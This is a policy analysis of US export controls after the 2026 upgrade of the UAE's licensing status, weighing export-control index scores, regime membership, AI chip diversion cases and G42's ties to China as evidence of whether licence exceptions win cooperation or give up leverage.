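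The BIS License Administration Enhancement Act has gone further. Rep. Michael McCaul, a Republican, introduced it in the House to enforce a presumption that BIS will refuse certain sensitive exports, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). In June, Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) reported that the bill had passed the committee and that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced it in the Senate. But a presumption of refusal matters only when an exporter has to apply for a licence, so by itself it would not affect chips that approved Emirati recipients can buy without one.

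Two other bills could apply to those sales. The GAIN AI Act would make companies offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to countries of concern, and Warren counts the UAE among those countries. Whether the act would cover the UAE after its upgrade depends on how the final text defines countries of concern. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Secretary to require security mechanisms for advanced chips. If these mechanisms let BIS detect that a chip had moved, they could also help with licence-free sales, because they would keep working after delivery. In July, when BIS announced the UAE upgrade, the White House and the chip industry strongly opposed the bills then before Congress to tighten chip controls, according to The Edge Singapore.

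## Whether regime members control exports better than non-members

On average, regime members control exports much better than non-members. But most non-members are small or poor countries that would never be candidates for a broad licence exception. Among the richer trading economies that might be candidates, some non-members score as well as typical members, and a few members score badly. The evidence is also much better on countries' laws and institutions than on how many controlled goods are diverted.

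### How the Peddling Peril Index scores countries

The fullest public comparison is an index from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-proliferation group. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, using information gathered in 2022 and 2023.

A country can earn up to 1,300 points. International commitments count for 100, legislation and the ability to monitor trade for 200 each, and enforcement and the ability to stop proliferation financing (payments that support weapons programmes) for 400 each. France came first with 1,083 points. North Korea came last with minus 188. Scores can be negative because the researchers also deduct points, for example for violations of United Nations sanctions.

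Enforcement is the most relevant category for licence exceptions, and the researchers measure it largely through proxies. Countries earn points for joining Interpol, having an extradition treaty with the United States or the United Kingdom, and having low corruption. Another indicator uses whether taxpayers can voluntarily disclose mistakes as a proxy for whether exporters can. None of the standard point-earning indicators measures the number of seized shipments, refused licences or convicted smugglers. Governments rarely publish such figures, and the researchers had to drop many indicators for lack of data.

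The index deducted points from 41 countries where at least two independent sources pointed to a systemic failure to control trade, but this still leaves a lot to judgement. Its indicators also mainly concern nuclear trade, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a country would notice a suspicious shipment of AI servers.

### Members and non-members compared

Comparing members' scores with non-members' is slightly circular because the index awards points for regime membership. Wassenaar, the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are worth 15 raw points each and the Australia Group 10, out of a possible 230 for international commitments. The index then scales that category down to 100 points, so a country in all four regimes gains about 24 points out of a total of 1,300.

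That is far too little to explain the gap between members' and non-members' scores. The 49 countries that belong to at least one regime average about 922 points, and the other 151 countries and territories average about 468. But the gap partly reflects wealth and stable government, since the second group includes Somalia, Haiti and many small islands.

The European Union allows a fairer comparison, because all its members apply the same control list. The 18 that belong to the missile regime average 981 points, and the nine that don't average 972. Membership can account for more than six of those nine points. All nine non-members belong to at least two other regimes, so the comparison can't show the effect of belonging to none. It suggests that one more membership adds little when countries already share the same law and similar institutions.

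Membership does not guarantee a good score either. China (578 points), Belarus (539) and Russia (464) all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Albright and colleagues write that trafficking cases show some of the group's members enforcing their laws "far better than other members", and that countries outside it often have much weaker laws or none. Yet 76 countries have comprehensive export-control legislation by the researchers' standard, so at least 27 of them are outside all four regimes.

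### Six countries in the index

The UAE ranks 36th in the world, ahead of Israel, India, Türkiye and Taiwan. The table also gives each country's score without the points for international commitments, which removes the direct reward for membership.

| Country | Regimes it belongs to | World rank | Total (of 1,300) | Without commitments (of 1,200) | Enforcement (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
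| Singapore | None | 5 | 1,041 | 971 | 348 |
| United Arab Emirates | None | 36 | 898 | 839 | 312 |
| Israel | None | 39 | 883 | 833 | 226 |
| India | All except the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 54 | 780 | 714 | 250 |
| Türkiye | All four | 60 | 738 | 642 | 188 |
| Taiwan | None | 62 | 734 | 701 | 174 |
| Average of the 30 countries in all four regimes | All four | – | 965 | 874 | 304 |

Without the points for international commitments, Singapore scores higher than all of the 30 countries that belong to all four regimes except France, the United States and the United Kingdom. The UAE scores a little below the average for those 30 countries, but above Luxembourg, Poland, Bulgaria, Argentina, Türkiye and Ukraine. The UAE received all 200 points for legislation, two more than Germany, and its enforcement score is slightly above the average. Its weak point is proliferation financing, where it scored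 163 points, compared with an average of 219 for the 30 countries.

Türkiye is nearly the reverse, with 96 points out of 100 for international commitments, level with Germany and Australia, but less than half the available points for enforcement. If the index is right, a licensing officer who looked only at membership would rank these two countries in the wrong order.

Taiwan's score probably understates its controls. Several enforcement indicators depend on reports to a United Nations committee or on membership of bodies that don't admit Taiwan, and the researchers mark it as difficult to rank. Taiwan has 199 points for legislation.

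These scores are decent evidence that not every non-member is a poor risk, but weaker evidence that the UAE can be trusted with particular goods, because a country can have a model law and an extradition treaty even if its customs service inspects very little. BIS could have cited the index in July 2026 as an outside assessment, but it would still have needed evidence that the UAE's controls work in practice.

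### Studies of what membership changes

Regimes mostly admit countries that already have working controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, considers whether an applicant enforces a legally based export-control system. Members would therefore score higher than non-members even if joining did not improve their controls.

If BIS only wants a quick sign that a country's controls are good, membership can be useful even if it did not cause them to be good. But anyone who argues that reserving licence exceptions for members will lead outsiders to reform has to show that countries improve their controls in order to join, or after joining.

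No study has convincingly separated the two for diversion. The nearest large study, *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026), covers trade as a whole. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their economies' size and the distance between them, to estimate whether pairs of countries in the same regime traded more than other pairs between 1965 and 2010. It found sizeable increases, comparable to those from preferential trade agreements, although the effect varied between regimes.

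This fits the idea that governments license exports to fellow members more readily. But total trade includes goods that the regimes do not control, such as cars and wheat, and a rise in it does not show whether members stop goods from reaching the wrong buyer. The period studied also ends before BIS created License Exception STA.

Alliances also complicate the result, because political ties could explain both the memberships and the trade. Fan, Handley and Limão's *Supplemental Appendix* lists when countries joined each regime and NATO, and 27 of the 30 NATO members in it belong to at least three regimes. Fuhrmann's *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (2008) examined alliances, conflict and democracy as separate possible explanations for dual-use trade.

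Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, comes closer to the question of diversion. The study uses more than 800 cases of illegal exports between 2007 and 2022 documented by the US government, and records each case's final destination and any countries the goods passed through. Starks treated the cases as a network of countries linked by illegal transfers, and used a statistical model to estimate which features of a country made a link more likely.

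Countries with more globalised economies were more likely to be involved in illegal dual-use transfers, and so were countries close to each other. There was mixed evidence that belonging to more regimes made a country more likely to receive such goods, which, if true, would weaken the case for the membership test.

The data do not show that membership makes controls worse. Members tend to have advanced industries that buy a lot of controlled technology, which creates more opportunities for illegal sales. Their governments may also be more willing to help American investigators, which would uncover more cases. Starks compares illegal exports to other "hidden populations", such as victims of human trafficking, because researchers see only the cases that someone detects. All the cases in the data come from American enforcement, so a country that the United States rarely investigates could appear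 to have few violations.

#### Different practice among members

Members also apply the same controls differently. Pryor (2016), in *Beyond Economics and Security*, compared American, British and Japanese exports of militarily sensitive technology to China from the late 1990s onwards. All three countries belong to all four regimes, yet their practice varied even for the same technologies. Pryor argues that economic and security interests explain only part of this variation, and that it also depends on which agencies take part in licensing, particularly whether the defence ministry does.

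Membership is an imperfect guide to what a country controls at a given time, because members sometimes don't adopt controls they have agreed to. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members unanimously added certain surveillance systems to their list, after discoveries that Western products had contributed to human rights abuses in countries including the UAE. The EU adopted the controls within a year. In the United States, a founding member, companies such as Google and Microsoft objected to BIS's draft rule, and in March 2016 the government said it would propose removing the controls from the list.

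### Türkiye, the UAE and goods for Russia

Neither Türkiye nor the UAE joined the Western sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the United States has since sanctioned companies in both countries for supplying Russia. According to Albright and colleagues, BIS also included both countries on a list of 18 common transshipment points through which restricted goods had passed on their way to Russia or Belarus.

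Eight of the 18 countries on the list belong to at least one regime: Brazil, China, India, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Serbia, South Africa and Türkiye. Members are overrepresented, since there are about three times as many non-members as members. But the list isn't adjusted for how much trade each country handles, and a country that trades little is of little use to a Russian buyer, even if it has no export controls.

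The 18 countries score above the world average in all five categories of the index. Smugglers need ports, banks, flights and companies that can plausibly order electronics, and these tend to be in countries with reasonably good institutions. This agrees with Starks's finding about globalised economies. A long record of diversion cases can therefore reflect a country's exposure as much as its negligence.

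Albright and colleagues also identified the closer allies Estonia, Finland and Latvia as transshipment points, although each belongs to at least three regimes. They traced dual-use goods in Russia's military programmes to suppliers in countries such as Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States.

The Russian case isn't an entirely fair test of the regimes. Many of the parts Russia needed for its weapons were ordinary commercial components that no control list covered, so a country could apply every list faithfully and still let them through. Russia is also a member of Wassenaar, so a Turkish sale of a Sensitive List item to Russia would not generate a notice to the other members. The regimes never committed Türkiye to treating Russia as a hostile destination.

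When BIS grants an exception, American officials want to be sure that a thermal camera sent to Istanbul or Dubai will not end up in Russia. Regime membership gives them little assurance of that. Sanctions listings don't distinguish Turkey from the UAE well either, because companies get listed when investigators find them, and the index deducts the same number of points for one listed company as for a hundred.

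The two countries' records therefore don't explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits STA to approved recipients in the UAE but not in Türkiye. If BIS thinks the risk of diversion through the UAE justifies a list of approved recipients, the evidence from Russia gives it a reason to consider one for Türkiye.

### Diversion cases and AI chips

The best-known case in the UAE is an older one, that of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network that used companies in Dubai. In the 2000s the US Commerce Department proposed to label some of the network's transshipment hubs "destinations of diversion concern". Albright and colleagues say the countries it had in mind then created control systems. The UAE passed its first export-control law in 2007.

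Regime members have had serious cases too, such as the diversions through Canada in the 1990s. Counting such cases would not produce a fair ranking, for the reasons that apply to Starks's data.

Most public cases involving AI chips concern South-East Asia. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers, which may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That November, American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Senator Warren cited serious warnings about G42, but they concern what might happen to American technology and do not document a diversion of chips.

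In November 2026, BIS singled out five countries for chip-diversion risk, of which only Brazil belongs to a regime. The choices didn't follow the index. Singapore ranks fifth in the world, Malaysia 40th, Brazil 50th, Thailand 55th and Indonesia 90th.

Both judgements can be right, because the index mostly measures whether a government has the means to control strategic goods, while BIS was judging where chips were likely to be diverted. Singapore could have excellent controls on nuclear equipment and still be an attractive place to set up a company that buys servers for someone else. The UAE's absence from the list of five doesn't prove that the risk there was low, since BIS had meant to keep controlling chip sales to unlisted Emirati companies under earlier rules.

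### What the UAE has done

Besides passing its laws, the UAE has agreed to help check some sales before they happen. When a German company applies to export nuclear-related goods to a buyer in the UAE, Germany's licensing agency sends the buyer's end-user declaration to its Emirati counterpart for review. Albright and colleagues recommend similar arrangements to other transit hubs, ideally with many suppliers and for most controlled goods.

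This is more useful than a general promise of cooperation, because an Emirati official can find out whether the buyer exists and has any use for the goods. It also gives a non-member some of the information it misses by not receiving the regimes' notices. But the German example covers only nuclear-related exports. A similar check on orders for AI servers or thermal cameras would address the present concern more directly.

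The UAE has also strengthened its financial controls. In February 2024 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and proliferation financing, removed the UAE from its list of countries under increased monitoring. The index used information from 2022 and 2023, so its low score for the UAE in this area may be out of date.

### Data that would settle more

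BIS holds some of the most useful evidence, and could publish the share of its end-use checks that failed in each country. Officials usually choose suspicious transactions to check, so a closely watched country would have a misleadingly high failure rate. BIS could correct for this by also checking a random sample of shipments, including some sent under STA.

For Türkiye and the UAE, the most useful trade figures would cover only the components found in Russian weapons, because total exports to Russia also include clothes, cars and telephones that Russians bought through third countries after Western companies left. Researchers could compare each country's exports of these components to Russia before and after 2022, then check whether they fell once its government tightened its rules. Turkish and Emirati figures for refused licences, seizures and prosecutions would show whether officials'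 actions contributed to any fall.

Finding out whether joining a regime improves a country's controls will be harder. The obvious method is to compare new members, from several years before they join until several years after, with similar countries that stay outside. But the index first appeared in 2017, and India is the only country to have joined any of the regimes since then. One case is not enough to show the effect of joining, especially as India was also building a defence partnership with Washington at the time, which may have affected its controls.

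AI chips should be easier to check, because servers are large, expensive and meant to stay in one place. BIS could audit a random sample of data centres in the UAE and other A:5 countries and count the missing chips. It could also compare approved Emirati recipients with buyers that still need a licence, which would test the approved list.

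## Whether exceptions win cooperation or give up leverage

A licence exception can reward a partner for what it has already done or give it a reason to do more. G42 cut its visible ties to China, and India joined three regimes, before BIS gave either broad access. The prospect of better terms may therefore have influenced them more than receiving them did.

### G42's ties to China

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, it had business ties with Huawei and Beijing Genomics Institute, both under US restrictions. It also says US officials once considered adding G42 to the Entity List. The report is partisan, though it draws largely on press investigations.

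The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that improved China's air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. FDD, a Washington think tank, described the technology as flight software in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) and argued that the disclosure should slow AI exports to the Gulf. The allegation rests on anonymous accounts of secret intelligence. The alleged transfer also predates G42's break with Huawei, so it helps explain Washington's concern but can't show whether the later changes worked.

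The sequence below comes mainly from TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

| Date | What G42 did | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2024 | Removed Huawei equipment and moved work to Microsoft's cloud | $1.5 billion from Microsoft, which took a board seat |
| By July 2024 | Passed its China fund to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm | No direct benefit |
| November 2025 | Accepted security and reporting conditions | A licence for up to 35,000 chips |
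| By February 2026 | Agreed to let US officials monitor the use of its data centres | No immediate benefit |
| July 2026 | No new step required at once | Licence-free chips until April 2027 |
| September 2026 | Explored selling a majority stake to American companies | Nothing yet |

Timing alone doesn't show that American pressure caused these changes. A Wall Street Journal account summarised by The Jerusalem Post is better evidence. According to that account, an intermediary told Emirati officials what Washington expected before it would let G42 have sensitive technology. G42 then reduced its exposure to China and accepted more security requirements. But it also wanted Microsoft's money, so it had a commercial reason to make some of the same changes.

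It is less clear how far the break went. The Senate Democrats cite the transfer to Lunate as evidence that G42 tried to hide its Chinese ties. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had cut those ties, to the best of his knowledge, after thorough checks. Both accounts could be partly right, since G42 can give up a Chinese investment while another Abu Dhabi firm takes it over.

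Helberg also described the monitoring system, which is meant to let American officials confirm that nobody is using G42's data centres in breach of US export rules. Such monitoring would be more useful than a promise of compliance, provided G42 can't choose what the officials see. The Senate Democrats object that G42 owns the compliance framework it announced that month and could shape it to suit its chip purchases.

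### Huawei and the F-35

American pressure was less successful in changing the Emirati government's own use of Huawei. In January 2021 the first Trump administration agreed to sell the UAE 50 F-35 fighters. The deal stalled over American concerns about Huawei's 5G equipment in the country, according to Breaking Defense. That December the UAE suspended the talks, citing cost and restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

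The UAE could find another good fighter jet, but G42 had no equally good source of AI chips. Replacing equipment in a national telephone network is also a much bigger job than replacing it at one company. The F-35 dispute therefore doesn't show that pressure over chips would have failed. If anything, it supports Leber and colleagues, who argue that control over computing power could be one of Washington's most valuable geopolitical assets.

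### What the UAE promised in 2025

The May 2025 agreement combined access to chips with promises about investment and regulation. According to the Senate Democrats, the preliminary terms would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The White House said at the time that the UAE would also bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

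The UAE's promises on investment are easier to track than those on regulation. Leber and colleagues write that the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to act on its investment pledges. TNW reports that the Emirati foreign trade minister told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule on its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. There is much less evidence on regulation. An Emirati control on AI chips would be a clear sign of progress.

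Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments tied to the upgrade and no visible concessions on China or Russia. Supporters could answer that the UAE had already done its share by helping in the war against Iran, whose drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE. By that argument, the upgrade rewards past conduct. It may encourage other partners to help Washington in a future crisis, but it gives the UAE itself less reason to change.

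### India after its 2018 upgrade

India's record is longer and more mixed. BIS moved India to Country Group A:5 in August 2018. The next month, India signed an agreement that let it receive encrypted American communications equipment. In October it signed a contract worth more than $5 billion for Russian S-400 air-defence systems, although major buyers of Russian weapons risked sanctions under American law.

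India became less dependent on Russian arms. According to SIPRI, Russia supplied 72 per cent of India's major arms imports in 2010–14, 55 per cent in 2015–19 and 36 per cent in 2020–24. But the decline began before the United States upgraded India's licensing status, and in 2020–24 France supplied almost as much as Russia. The war in Ukraine also limited what Russia could deliver. The figures are therefore weak evidence that easier American licensing changed India's purchases.

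Technology cooperation also grew. The United States and India agreed in 2020 to share sensitive geographic data and in 2023 launched an initiative covering AI, semiconductors and jet engines. BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the Entity List in January 2025. Easier licensing probably helped companies do some of this work, but India also had a strong reason to move closer to Washington after its troops fought Chinese soldiers on the disputed border in 2020.

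The upgrade did not bring India into the Western controls on Russia. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned more than a dozen Indian companies for supplying Russia.

India has joined no other regime since 2018, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group still hasn't admitted it. Admission depends on the existing members, so this isn't good evidence that India lost interest after receiving its reward. It does show that the United States could not deliver the full membership it had hoped the upgrade would help India gain.

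### Whether Washington would take a benefit back

BIS has never removed a country from Country Group A:5. After Türkiye bought Russia's S-400 air-defence system, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 and barred new export licences for its arms procurement agency in 2020, but Türkiye stayed in A:5. India also kept its place when President Trump imposed an extra tariff on Indian goods in August 2025 over India's purchases of Russian oil.

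In a more extreme case, Washington ended Hong Kong's preferential access to licence exceptions in 2020, after China imposed a national security law there. But the cases of Türkiye and India suggest that Washington usually prefers a narrower penalty to downgrading a whole country. This makes the November 2026 chip rule's threat to downgrade countries harder to believe, at least for close partners.

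It is easier for BIS to end access for a named company than for the Emirati armed forces. G42's approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS can simply let it lapse. To end the armed forces' access, BIS would have to amend the rule and openly penalise a military partner.

G42 could weaken the threat by buying early. Suppose it wants 100,000 chips a year for five years. If they arrive steadily from July 2026, it will have about 75,000 by the deadline, with 425,000 still to come. If it can get 300,000 delivered by then, it will have only 200,000 left to lose. The July rule sets no limit on quantity, though construction, electricity and Nvidia's production limit how quickly G42 could do this. G42 would still want newer chips later.

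A cutoff would also harm US interests. OpenAI plans a $30 billion site in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building the data centres, so letting G42's approval lapse could hurt an American company as well as an Emirati one.

### G42's progress towards becoming American

According to Leber and colleagues, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW says the options include bringing in an American majority shareholder or creating a new US-based vehicle, and that G42 has made no final decision. AGBI reported that G42 had also explored raising billions of dollars from outside investors.

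G42 has been expanding in the United States without becoming an American company. Filings show that it set up a Delaware company, G42 USA, in January 2025, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 to expand in US as UAE continues AI push* (2025). Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported in May that Core42 had taken 20 megawatts of capacity at the Minneapolis site. Neither step gives American investors control of the parent company. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42, but those stakes haven't secured permanent access.

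The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Bloomberg's sources linked the talks to chip access after April. But G42 also needs to believe that a sale would bring lasting access. TNW argues that American ownership would free G42 from renewals, but the July rule does not go that far. BIS has not promised permanent approval, and it can remove American companies from the list too. G42 would be selling something hard to recover in return for a permission that Washington could still withdraw.

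### Whether other countries want the same terms

Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have asked publicly. Governments can make such requests in private, so the lack of a public request is weak evidence that it isn't interested.

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel would want different things. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in Country Group D:4, so their companies generally need licences for AI chips and would gain the most from the UAE's terms. The Saudi company Humain once spoke of buying 600,000 chips over three years, according to Leber and colleagues, but its November 2025 licence covered up to 35,000. The general licence requirement for chips already does not apply to Israel, so its main gain from joining Country Group A:5 would be access to more sensitive goods under License Exception STA.

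The November rule introduced a chip licence requirement for most buyers in Singapore, so its government has more reason to ask for relief from that rule than for A:5 status. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and could show what affected governments and companies want.

Saudi Arabia could also offer investment and military cooperation, so BIS would have to explain why these counted for the UAE but not for Saudi Arabia. If BIS granted a Saudi request, the UAE would lose some of its advantage and other governments would have a stronger case for asking. If it refused, Saudi officials could reasonably conclude that wartime help or access to the White House mattered more than export controls. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, approached the White House directly after the Iran war began.

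### What happens to the regimes

The UAE received much of the American trade benefit associated with regime membership without joining. Another country might now seek a bilateral deal instead of membership, especially if it expects a member to veto its application. The benefits it would miss, such as the regimes' confidential notices, may matter less to a government that mainly wants to buy technology.

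It is too early to see this effect. Membership had largely stopped growing long before July 2026, so another year without new members would prove little. Most countries also can't offer Washington a major air base or hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so they may not see the UAE's route as open to them.

A more immediate problem is that an exception can bypass the notices that Wassenaar members send one another. Suppose Germany refuses to sell an Emirati ministry a thermal camera on the Sensitive List, and an American company then ships a similar one under STA. If the company had applied for a licence, American officials could have checked Germany's refusal before deciding. Under the exception, they don't review the sale and may have no licence approval to report to Germany. The company would report the shipment too late to stop it.

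Other regime members do not seem to have objected publicly to the UAE's upgrade, perhaps because of their own commercial interests or because regime meetings are confidential. A government that disliked the decision would also have little basis for a formal complaint, since Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions to each member.

### How exceptions could spread common practice

Supporters can argue that favourable treatment draws outsiders into a shared system even if they never join a regime. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reported Core42's narrower claim that the UAE's upgrade would make AI more secure. STA requires buyers to keep records and accept limits on resale. Helberg said the monitoring system at G42 might spread to other countries in Pax Silica, the State Department's programme for securing the AI supply chain.

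This argument is more convincing when the benefit depends on a country changing its practices. BIS took that approach in November 2026 with the five countries it singled out for chip diversion. According to Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026), officials reviewing licences for those countries will consider how effective their export controls are and how well they coordinate with BIS on enforcement. Malaysia, for instance, could improve its companies' chances of getting licences by stopping more suspicious shipments, without waiting for the consent of Wassenaar's 42 members.

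The July rule requires less of the Emirati government, whose agencies have access with no expiry date, and applies its strongest conditions to companies. It could therefore make G42 a more careful buyer without doing much to improve Emirati customs inspections or licensing. It would also spread American practices, which other regime members had no part in writing.

### Events to watch before the end of 2027

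| Event | Evidence that exceptions win cooperation | Evidence that the United States gave up leverage |
|---|---|---|
| G42's approval expires in April | BIS renews it after G42 accepts American control or stronger public safeguards | BIS renews it without G42 meeting a clear condition |
| Chinese customers use Emirati data centres | Operators obtain the required licences or stop the service | BIS finds large-scale unlicensed use and does not respond |
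| The UAE revises its export controls | It controls AI chips and publishes enforcement results | It seeks more approved recipients without making either change |
| Another non-member enters A:5 | It first adopts matching controls and accepts checks | It receives the status mainly for investment or military help |
| A regime applicant gets better US terms | It continues its application and improves its controls | It drops the application |

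The first test will come around 17 February 2027, the deadline for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale to obtain licences. BIS could publish how many operators in the UAE applied, which would be more informative than another statement that the two governments are cooperating.

If BIS decides in April to let G42's approval lapse but then licenses every order without new conditions, the company will have more paperwork and Washington will have gained little. A sale of G42 to American investors would be stronger evidence of US leverage, especially if they could appoint its managers and inspect its data centres. A minority stake or another Delaware subsidiary would be weak evidence of it.
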